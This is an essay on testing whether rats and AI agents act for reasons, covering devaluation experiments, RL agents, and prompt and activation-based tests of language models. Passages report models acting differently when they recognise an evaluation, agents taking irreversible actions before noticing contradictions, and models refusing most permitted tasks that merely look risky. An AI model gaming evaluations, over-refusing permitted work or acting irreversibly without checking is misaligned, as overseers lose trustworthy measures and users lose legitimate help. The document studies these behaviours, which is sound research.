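Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half received the lithium injection straight after a session with the sugar, and half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but performed the first just as often. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill also performed the first action less. So a rat can know what an action leads to and carry on because it hasn't yet discovered that it dislikes the result. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that people's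 goal-directed actions can look like habits if the experimenter hasn't succeeded in making the outcome unwelcome.

Passing the test is not fully reliable evidence either. Balleine and colleagues think the rat's second action was influenced by a reflex-like response to expecting a reward, like the one that makes a dog salivate. If so, only the first action clearly depended on what the rat had learned about the sugar's value.

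### Belief, desire and a pigeon that cannot stop

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued that experiments like these can provide evidence of beliefs and desires in animals. As *GOALIATH* summarises their view, a goal-directed action must meet two criteria. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). The moderately trained rats appear to meet both, because no longer wanting the pellets gives a rat a reason to press less only if it also believes that pressing produces them.

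In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) insist on this sort of evidence because evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so an animal's behaviour in its natural setting will usually look sensible whether or not it has beliefs. Experimenters therefore have to put animals in situations where a belief and a fixed reaction would lead to different behaviour.

One such situation is the omission schedule, in which the animal gets food only if it does *not* respond. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer came with food. But as soon as the pigeon stopped, the signal came with food again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

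Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably keep believing that approaching food works. Chicks in one such experiment still got food about 30% of the time, which could be enough to sustain the belief. The pigeon's record counts against this explanation. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it made the pigeon start pecking again.

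Heyes and Dickinson's argument establishes the fairly modest claim that the rat has one state about what pressing does and another about what pellets are worth, and that the two combine sensibly. This still requires more than a reliable cause of pressing. The climber in Davidson's example also had a belief and a desire that fitted what happened, but they did not combine to produce a choice.

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock argues that animals without language can act for reasons. He takes reasons to be facts about the world, so a rat only has to respond to what the lever does and needs no opinion about its own beliefs. Mistaking reasons for mental states makes this look harder than it is, he argues, because acting in the light of one might then seem to require an animal to think about its own mind. Dancy takes the same view of people's reasons, and it removes one motive for the report requirement.

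Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, adds that an animal's reasons can be confined to particular contexts. On her account, a reason belongs to the animal only if it is connected with other reasons and the animal can make mistakes, but the animal need not be able to use what it knows in every kind of inference. She calls these limited areas of reasoning "islands of practical rationality". The rats in the comparison group meet the condition about mistakes, since they kept pressing the lever for pellets when it delivered none.

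### The same test on two learning agents

Daw pairs the rat's two kinds of control with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Habit corresponds to model-free learning, which stores how good each action has turned out to be. Goal-directed control means choosing an action by combining what it is expected to bring about with how much that outcome is now worth, and it corresponds to model-based learning. For a single choice, a model-based agent calculates

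value of action a = Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, u(o) is what that outcome is worth, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The agent stores P and u separately and combines them when it has to choose. A model-free agent stores only the total.

The maintenance agent could be built in two versions, one of each type. Waiting saves the backup nine times in ten, because a few backups fail anyway. A saved backup is worth 5, a restart on time 1, and a late restart 0.4. After enough nights both agents value waiting at 0.9 × 5 + 0.4 = 4.9 and restarting at 1, so both wait.

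The company then moves to a different backup system, which makes the old backups worthless. Engineers show both agents a series of finished backups, each with a reward of 0, without asking them to decide whether to restart, much as the rats ate their pellets away from the lever. The model-based agent lowers the value of a finished backup from 5 to 0. The model-free agent stores a value for waiting but none for a backup, and the value for waiting stays the same because the agent hasn't waited.

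| | Value of waiting | Value of restarting | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents, before the change | 4.9 | 1 | Waits |
| Model-free agent, first night after | 4.9 | 1 | Waits |
| Model-based agent, first night after | 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 1 | Restarts |

The model-free agent eventually catches up. If it corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time it waits, the estimate after n nights is 0.4 + 4.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 1 after 20 nights. Anyone who observed the two agents only before the change, or a month after it, would find no difference between them.

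The test works on a machine only if the change is new to the agent. If the model-free agent's training had included nights marked "backup obsolete", it would have stored a separate value for waiting on those nights. It would then switch as soon as it saw the mark, without any representation of what waiting achieves.

Daw and colleagues think that rats have controllers of both types, and that the brain follows whichever currently has the less uncertain estimate. Searching through a model makes good use of limited experience, but errors build up during the search, whereas stored values become reliable with long practice. This would explain Adams's result with 100 and 500 rewards. Artificial agents can show the same pattern. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes an experiment in which simulated agents were trained to leave through one exit before the other exit became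 the goal. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of practice changed their behaviour significantly, and agents with more practice were more habitual.

### Whether searching ahead is acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Such a system represents which states are likely to follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and it uses this information to choose. Some of the facts it represents count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and it acts for reasons because it acts on those facts.

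Both maintenance agents have an internal state that detects the backup, and learning has put that state to use, so Dretske would count both as acting. But only the model-based agent also represents that waiting will probably save the backup. That is a consideration in favour of waiting, and the agent stops waiting when the consideration loses its force. The model-free agent attaches a number to waiting but does not represent what is good about it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency itself.

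In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. Dung's account measures agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality, which is the capacity to act for reasons. He counts goal-directed control as a high degree of goal-directedness but thinks intentionality requires more. He worries about processes such as motor control. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the likely results of different movements using representations that she can neither reflect on nor experience. If calculating outcomes were enough for intentionality, each small adjustment of her fingers might count as something she did for a reason.

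Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them as a result. He borrows an account of belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On their account, the system's information must be sufficiently separate from its motivation and able to combine with other information and motives. The information also needs some internal structure, such as elements that stand for objects and properties, and the system must adjust it in light of new evidence. Dung thinks it conceivable that some present or near-future model-based systems meet these conditions.

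The model-based maintenance agent partly meets this standard. When the backups became worthless, it changed u and left P alone, so its information about the effects of waiting is separate from its preferences. To have a belief in this sense, it would also need to use that information for other purposes, such as predicting how full the disk will be by morning. It has no capacity for reflection, because nothing in it represents the backup's survival *as* a reason.

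Dung's objection succeeds against the claim that calculating outcomes is enough, but it less clearly supports requiring reflection. The representations that guide someone's fingers are probably locked into motor control and can't combine with her other information and motives. If so, the belief condition already excludes them, and the reflection requirement needs a separate defence, perhaps along Korsgaard's lines. That requirement would also exclude a rat that presses less for spoiled pellets if, as is likely, the rat doesn't reflect on anything. Dung avoids this consequence by claiming only that beliefs and reflection are together sufficient. He leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in some less sophisticated way, so his account gives no ground for denying that the rat, or the model-based agent, acts for reasons.

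### Whether passing the test shows an ability to refrain

A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets has changed its behavior in response to a reason. By the weak standard of reasons-responsiveness, this shows that it could have refrained all along.

But devaluation removes the desire that moved the rat, while the refraining requirement concerns a state that the agent is still in. After the lithium, the rat has no appetite for pellets to resist. Similarly, the model-based agent restarts the server because a saved backup is now worth nothing to it, which is different from restarting for an urgent patch while the backup still matters.

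Omission schedules come closer to testing whether an animal can refrain. The animal still wants the food and the signal still appears, but it gets the food only if it holds back. The pigeon fails this test. It repeatedly stops pecking, but never because stopping brings food, so an observer who saw only the pauses would wrongly think it was refraining. An animal that learned to hold back consistently under these conditions, while still wanting the food, would be much better evidence of an ability to refrain than one that had passed a devaluation test.

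Sripada argues that reinforcement learners face a limit that no such experiment could remove. The designer, or biology, fixes a reward function that determines what the agent ultimately aims at. Take an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no errors, it can only choose cheese. Making some choices random doesn't remove this limit, and neither does adding a second reward function that selects the first, because the second is then the fixed one. Nor does rewarding the agent for doing whatever morality requires, since the designer could just as well have rewarded whatever selfishness requires.

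Part of this conclusion comes from the definition of competence. If "without errors" means "in line with the reward function", an agent that chose grapes would by definition have made an error, so we learn little about its abilities from the "cannot". List and Alvarez would probably say that the agent is able to take the grapes but has no motive to, as with Luther. Sripada's stronger point is that the agent also has no rational way to acquire a different motive, because learning adjusts its actions to the reward function and never the reverse. This is a serious reason against holding such an agent responsible. But this limit doesn't stop the agent from giving up one thing it values for another it values more, which is all that refraining for the sake of a patch involves.

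### Attempts to test language models

Language models are hard to place in this scheme. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all reinforcement learning on language models is model-free, but the earlier training on text can be seen as having already built a model of how language, and indirectly the world, continues. Also, "model-free" describes the training procedure, so a network trained this way might still have learned to work out the consequences of its actions. How it behaves after an outcome is devalued would be some evidence of whether it had.

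As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a full devaluation experiment on a language model. One possible experiment would have the maintenance agent look after servers for many nights and find that waiting saves the backups. In a separate task, the agent would try to restore files from those backups and find that every backup is empty. The engineers would then return it to the night shift, with no further feedback, and see whether it still waits. A second copy of the agent would find a different set of files empty, so that any general effect of bad news would show up in both copies. The engineers should also check that the first copy treats the backups as useless, as Adams and Dickinson checked that their rats had stopped eating the pellets.

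Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, raise a problem with psychiatric experiments on AI that would also affect this test. Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what sensible people do with useless backups, so it might restart because that is how such stories usually continue. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states, and none had excluded this kind of extrapolation from training text. An experimenter could reduce the problem by using invented outcomes that match no familiar story and whose worth the agent can discover only by acting.

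How the agent learns of the change may also matter. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught people to fear a face by giving them a shock, letting them watch someone else get one, or telling them that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the first two groups still reacted, but the people who had only been told about the shock did not. Writing "these backups are worthless" into a model's instructions may therefore not be the same manipulation as letting the model find that out.

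Some published work covers parts of the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent in a grid world still pursues its goal when the layout changes but the task stays equally difficult. This is closer to the belief criterion than to the desire criterion, since the goal stays equally worthwhile. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is closer to the desire criterion. The researchers gave seven language models pairs of identical tasks, such as writing an essay or translating a text from Chinese, that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. For example, success might save a certain number of lives in one country or another. Judges who didn't know about the consequences then compared the results. The study reports a gap between what the models preferred and how well they worked.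 If a rat pressed no harder for a food it liked better, we would doubt how far its liking controlled its pressing. But a model that already does its best on every essay has no room to improve, so the gap is only weak evidence that the preferences don't affect the models' work.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment that gives a model feedback without words. The model would move through a maze containing tiles called Gold and Mold, and the experimenter would reward or punish its moves by altering its activations. If the model learned from this, it should do better than an untrained copy once the feedback stopped. The experimenter would then reverse the feedback and see whether the model came to pursue Mold and avoid Gold. A model-free learner could pass both parts, because it would experience the new feedback while making the moves being tested. To make this a devaluation test,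 the experimenter would have to make Gold unwelcome outside the maze and then look at the model's first few moves on its return.

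## Testing language models by changing what they are told

A language model gets almost all its information about its situation from text, so an experimenter can change one fact and keep the rest of the text the same. If the model then acts differently, that fact affected its behavior.

For the maintenance agent, an engineer could write two prompts with the same server, schedule and instructions. One prompt lists a backup among the running jobs. The other replaces it with a harmless job, such as a log cleanup, to keep the list the same length. She runs each prompt 100 times and counts the postponements. If the agent postpones 91 times with the backup and 6 times without it, the backup raises the postponement rate by 85 percentage points.

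It is hard to change only one thing in a scenario. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models act and when they first ask the user, using 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature, such as whether a deletion can be undone. A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 41.7 points to 12.0.

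The agent should also make the decision itself, not just comment on one. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked the user less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting.

### Adding a reason against

The 85-point difference shows that the agent responds to backups, but not that it could have refrained from acting on one. Removing the backup removes the state that led the agent to act, much as devaluation removes a rat's appetite. To test refraining, the engineer has to leave the backup in place and add a good reason to restart anyway, such as an urgent patch. Varying the backup and the patch independently gives four combinations, shown here with invented figures for two systems.

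| Postponements in 100 runs | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither backup nor urgent patch | 6 | 6 |
| Backup only | 91 | 91 |
| Urgent patch only | 5 | 5 |
| Backup and urgent patch | 12 | 89 |

Only the last row separates the two systems. With a patch pending, the backup adds 7 postponements in system A (12 − 5) and 84 in system B (89 − 5). Both systems respond to the backup, but only A responds much less when a pending patch gives it a reason not to postpone.

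The patch-only row is needed because B might postpone whenever a patch is mentioned, whether or not a backup is running. If B had postponed 90 times with only a patch pending, that could explain its 89 postponements in the last row.

A's 12 could also have occurred because the patch distracted the agent and it never registered the backup. In that case, there was nothing for it to refrain from acting on. The engineer can check this by also telling the agent to warn the owner of any backup it is about to interrupt. If A sends the warning and restarts, it had registered the backup.

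A result like A's is good evidence of reasons-responsiveness. It doesn't show that A has a two-way power of Steward's kind, because the patch changes the prior conditions. It also doesn't show whether A can explain why it waited. B's result is limited too, because B might still restart if something worse happened, such as a fire in the server room.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 263 pairs of tasks for agents with tools. Each pair has two versions of a task, and the second contains a single change that gives the agent a reason not to do what the user asks, such as two records that contradict each other. The agent gets a pair right only if it acts in the first version and declines or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can't score above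 25%. Of 17 models available in spring 2026, the best got 59.5% of pairs right and 13 got fewer than half. An agent can also fail a pair by making a mistake in the first version, so the score doesn't measure restraint alone.

Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. They then recognised this as a reason not to act and stopped, but the flight was already cancelled.

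### Choosing whether to look for safety evidence

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave models the role of a professional about to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with an emergency triage tool. The model could inspect safety evidence first or skip it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez varied the field, the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspecting, and how the prompt presented the evidence. Four models each went through the resulting 900 scenarios five times.

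Tafveez then took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, changed one factor, and counted how often the model now inspected it.

| Change | Skips that became inspections |
| --- | --- |
| Inspecting becomes free | 91–100%, depending on the model |
| The possible problem becomes more severe | 79–100% |
| The probability of a problem rises to 70% | o3 9%, GPT-5.5 19%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%, Claude Opus 4.8 66% |
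| The duty to fix any problem disappears | GPT-5.5 0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, o3 64% (no suitable cases for Opus) |
| A named report replaces vague background records | 48–80% |

The severity result bears most directly on refraining. The skipped inspections came disproportionately from scenarios where inspecting was expensive, and raising the severity did not change that cost. So the models often stopped acting on a consideration that was still present, as system A does.

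The probability result is less impressive, because three of the four models mostly went on skipping the inspection after the probability of a problem rose to 70%. If an undetected problem always ruins the launch and the probability of a problem is p, skipping earns 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. Inspecting, which deducts c points, earns 100(1 − p) − c on average, because the model can cancel the launch if it finds a problem. Inspecting is therefore better whenever 150p is greater than c. If inspecting deducts 60 points, a model should skip when the probability is 10% (15 is less than 60) and inspect when it is 70% (105 is more than 60).

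Some of those skips may have been sensible, since a minor problem might not ruin a launch. But the full set of scenarios shows the same imbalance. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points for any model, while raising the severity from negligible to high increased o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%. These models respond to reasons, but not quite in the pattern one would expect from an agent that recognises them regularly.

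Tafveez chose to edit cases where a change was likely to matter, so the percentages in the table show what can change a model's behavior, not how often it does so in general.

A further experiment crossed the cost of evidence with a duty to fix problems in 50 scenarios. With free evidence and no duty, all four models always inspected the evidence. A cost of 60 points cut GPT-5.5's inspection rate to 33%, but adding a duty to fix any problem, with a risk of delay or cancellation, raised it to 55%. For o3, the same duty reduced inspection of free evidence from 100% to 40%. An experimenter who varied the duty only when evidence was free would have concluded that GPT-5.5 ignored the duty.

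### Choosing between imperfect options

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The problems had three themes: drugs, public policies and software. Drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was ever better on every attribute, so every choice went against some consideration. Each problem appeared in four versions that varied the order of the attributes and of the options, and the models answered each version three times.

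For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni used the choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, each d is the number of levels by which A is better than B on an attribute (from −2 to 2), and each β is that attribute's weight. The term β₀ allows for a general leaning towards A or B.

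On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, and picking the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. In two control versions, an irrelevant attribute (the symmetry of a drug's packaging or the thickness of its label's border) replaced durability, and the formula identified it as the main influence in fewer than 2% of cases. The models therefore responded mostly to attributes that matter for the task, and gave them fairly stable weights.

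The attribute a model named as most important matched the formula's main influence 61.0% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni found that removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time.

### A score for intentional behaviour

Chiappetta and Mahari would give a whole system one score instead of testing particular considerations. The score is the simple average of the system's marks out of 4 on their five dimensions. An average of at least 3.0 puts a system on the second-highest of five levels, and 3.6 puts it on the highest. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0.

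An average can hide a 0 for volition, which means that a system does nothing without a prompt. A system with that mark also scores 3.0 if it gets 4 for purpose, foresight and commitment and 3 for coherence. None of the five marks directly measures whether a system changes its plan for a good reason. A system earns a high mark for commitment by sticking to its plan despite disturbances, so evaluators who treated the urgent patch as a disturbance might rate system B above system A. Chiappetta and Mahari also warn that a system might imitate intentional behaviour during the evaluation but not in later use.

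### Reacting to words

System A may have reacted only to the word "urgent", so the engineer has to vary the words and the facts separately, as Pochampally did in six small sets of scenarios. One set paired both "permanently delete" and "remove" with a disposable cache file and with a student's thesis. In every set, the actual stakes changed the models' average rate of acting at least as much as the wording did. For code changes, the stakes changed the rate by 94 points and the wording changed it by 6, though for sending email each changed it by only 1 point.

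Overall scores can't replace this control. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with human annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models' decisions moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them.

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) found more dependence on appearances. They independently varied how risky a task looked and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of permitted tasks that looked risky. The first figure alone would have made it seem much better at judging when to hold back. A version of Qwen3.8-27B labelled "uncensored" completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks but blocked only 66.4% of the forbidden ones.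 Yang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards work largely as a general level of caution.

According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), adding a word such as "not" or "never" to a prompt changed models' correct answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. A model might therefore react to the words "urgent patch" even in a sentence that denies there is one. As another control, the engineer could write "no urgent patch is pending" in the prompts without a patch, so that those words appear in all four cells.

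Paraphrases help too, but someone has to check that they mean the same thing. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) challenged models' answers in several wordings meant to be equivalent. Models abandoned the question 0.9% of the time under one wording and 25% to 30% of the time under three others. Those three left out a request to reconsider, so the models were reacting to a real difference in what the challenge asked for.

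### Following a second rule

If a programmer added "unless an urgent patch is pending" to the ten-line script, the script would produce exactly system A's pattern. The four-cell test therefore can't show that A weighed the patch against the backup. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) similarly distinguishes giving appropriate answers to moral problems from weighing the values that conflict in them.

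Models sometimes apply a rule where a person would weigh the circumstances. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) describes an example from earlier research on exceptions to instructions, in which an agent with $10 to spend on flour almost always refused to pay $10.01.

To tell whether an agent is weighing two considerations or following a second rule, the engineer can vary the strength of both. Suppose patches have urgency scores from 0 to 10. An agent that weighs might restart for a patch scored 4 if the company has three other copies of the data, but only for a 9 if it has none. An agent with the fixed rule "restart for a 7 or more" would use the same threshold however much the backup mattered.

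The threshold also has to remain stable when the wording changes slightly. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with an inconvenience, and found that minor changes to the prompt substantially changed their decisions. Switching from English to another language had by far the largest effect.

Freedman and Toni's results count against one simple kind of rule, in which a model chooses by its most important attribute and uses the others only to break ties. Under such a rule, an option that is one level better on the most important attribute must win even if it is two levels worse on all the others. This requires that attribute to have more than two-thirds of the total weight. When Qwen3-14B chose between policies without extended reasoning, effectiveness had the largest weight, but only about 40% of the total, and compliance and safety together could outweigh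 it.

This isn't conclusive, because a model that used only one attribute on each run, but a different one each time, could produce similar weights. A long enough list of rules could also reproduce any pattern of choices. But it becomes harder to believe that the agent is following such a list if it also responds sensibly to considerations that nobody is likely to have written a rule for, such as water leaking towards the server rack.

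### Chance variation

With random sampling, a single run of each cell could easily mislead the engineer. System B would show A's pattern about 9% of the time (0.94 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.11), and A would fail to show its own pattern about 28% of the time. With 100 runs per cell, a count of 12 has a standard error of about 3, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 12 and 89. Chance could explain the gap between A's 12 and 5, so the engineer shouldn't conclude that the backup still influences A when a patch is pending.

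Always taking the most likely token removes the variation between runs, but the engineer still wouldn't know how close the model had been to giving the other answer.

Repeated runs also can't show whether even an irrelevant change to the prompt would have altered the decision. To test that, she needs a placebo, such as a line about a pending printer driver update. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a neutral sentence to a model's unfinished reasoning changed its preferred action in 9.6% of cases. The patch has to have a clearly larger effect than the placebo.

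In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations, and repeated each dilemma ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, although many cases divided physicians. Chandak and colleagues report that the recommendations still responded to substantive changes in the values at stake. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' choices.

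### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises an experiment. Four combinations of backups and patches look more like a test than ordinary overnight work. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias being measured. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence is mixed, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

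Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is not a sufficient control. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions being tested.

The engineer can make the test less obvious by scattering the four cells among ordinary nights of work, or by replaying a real incident with one fact changed. She can also leave the test's purpose out of the prompt. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents acted as auditors under pressure from a client, with a prompt that mentioned neither pressure nor independence. The engineer could then run all four cells again with a note that this is an evaluation. If system A's pattern is the same with and without the note, awareness of the test is less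 likely to explain it, though system A may have recognised the test both times.

A reaction to keywords would undermine A's result in a way that awareness of a test would not. If A restarts only because it expects an examiner to approve, the engineer is wrong to think that its reason was the danger to the server. But A has still withheld its usual response to a backup it had registered, and did so because of something that favoured restarting.

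## Testing language models by reading and altering their internal states

Changing the maintenance agent's prompt can show which facts affect its decision, but not which internal states they act through. An engineer with access to the network can look for a state that registers the backup, alter it, and see whether the agent still waits.

### Finding a state and showing that the model uses it

To find such a state, the engineer could record the agent's activations on many nights and train a probe to tell nights with a backup from nights without one. If the probe is accurate on new nights, the activations contain information about backups. But this doesn't show that the agent waits because of that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the network doesn't use. A probe could probably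 detect the company's restart policy just as easily, even though the policy played no part in the delay.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews attempts to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by altering that information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises one of these, in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They concluded that how well a probe can read a property is not correlated with how important the property is to the task.

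A more precise method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain in detail. The engineer runs the model on two prompts that differ in one fact and copies selected activations from one run into the other. She can do this in two directions:

1. She copies activations from a night without a backup into a run on a night with one. If the agent now restarts the server, the activations she overwrote were necessary for waiting.
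2. She copies activations from a night with a backup into a run on a night without one. If the agent now waits, the copied activations were sufficient for waiting.

These are close to List's two counterfactuals for a difference-making cause, applied directly to the internal state.

Removing a state and adding it can give different answers. On the night with both a backup and a database migration, removing the backup state alone would change nothing, but adding it on a quiet night would still make the agent wait. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that redundancy is common in neural networks, so researchers who only remove states will systematically miss some causes. Some networks also have reserve components that take over when an edit disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which reserve components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

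### A grid with a key and a locked door

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses probes and edits to study one agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers wanted to know whether its bad moves came from mistaken beliefs, from odd preferences, or from a failure to act on either.

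They estimated its beliefs with probes for its position, the key and the door. The probes used activations from the last three tokens of the prompt and, separately, the last three tokens of the reasoning. Together, the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the game.

The researchers estimated values using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that would best explain an agent's choices. They calculated a value for each state from the activations associated with it, and adjusted the calculation until the model's moves tended to lead to high-value states. In the "before reasoning" condition, they made the model choose a move immediately.

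The belief-action gap R compares the move the agent made, a, with the best available move:

R = max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

g is the estimated value of a state, and E is an average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities from the probes. R is how much better the agent could have done, judged by its own estimated beliefs and values. Suppose the probes give a 75% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 25% chance that it is in cell B.

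| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If the agent goes right, R is 3 − 2 = 1. An agent that knew its position could expect 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.25. R excludes the 1.25 difference between 4.25 and 3 because that loss comes from uncertainty, not from acting against the agent's beliefs.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. In states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% afterwards, and the average loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So reasoning seems to have made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs and values without making the decoded beliefs more precise.

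It is hard to know how much of this fall in inconsistency is real. The value model predicted 29.2% of moves from new positions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. A poorly fitting value model makes an agent look inconsistent whatever it is doing, so some of the fall may only reflect a better fit. The researchers also fitted the two value models separately, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both. The model's position may have become vaguer at the last three tokens because the model no longer needed it there by the end of its reasoning. It could still get its position from earlier tokens, so it need not have lost track of where it was.

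### When the choice settles

The researchers also measured when the model settled on a move. In 1,276 decisions, they cut its reasoning off at up to 80 points and made it choose a move at each one. They counted the model as committed from the earliest point after which its preferred move never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in the text announcing the final move. The model's preference had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of these cases, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

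The model's preferred move changed six times on average before commitment, and in 63% of decisions the text had already mentioned some move as a candidate by then. Its commitment therefore doesn't mean that it had chosen a move before any reasoning and then generated the reasoning for show. The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance that the preference would change again.

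Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a more abrupt change when models solved mathematics, logic and science problems. A single sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. They then altered 20% of the numbers in parts of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came up to the decisive sentence, and in 95% when they came after it. The later text often expressed doubts and repeated checks, but these rarely affected the answer.

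### Editing the text and editing the activations

In the grid study, changing the reasoning text had a large effect. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the added reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move for the prompt only 13% to 17%. The researchers also tried adding a one-sentence claim that the model's second most probable move was correct.

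Editing the activations had much less effect. The edits covered up to 12 tokens at the end of the unfinished reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was.

| Edit | How often the model switched to the intended move |
| --- | --- |
| Adding a sentence in favour of that move, when the eventual move had a probability below 70% | 100% |
| Adding the same sentence, when the eventual move had a probability of at least 95% | 62.5% |
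| Shifting the activations in a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
| Shifting them equally far in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Copying a small part of the activations from a run that favoured the intended move | 0% |
| Copying all the activations for those tokens at the best layer tested | 20.8% |

The comparison between adding a sentence and editing activations is uneven, because the network processes an added sentence at every layer, whereas the edits changed a few tokens and left all the earlier reasoning available. The edits also did not directly test the state that the probe had found, because the probe detected how decided the model was and the edits were meant to change which move it favoured.

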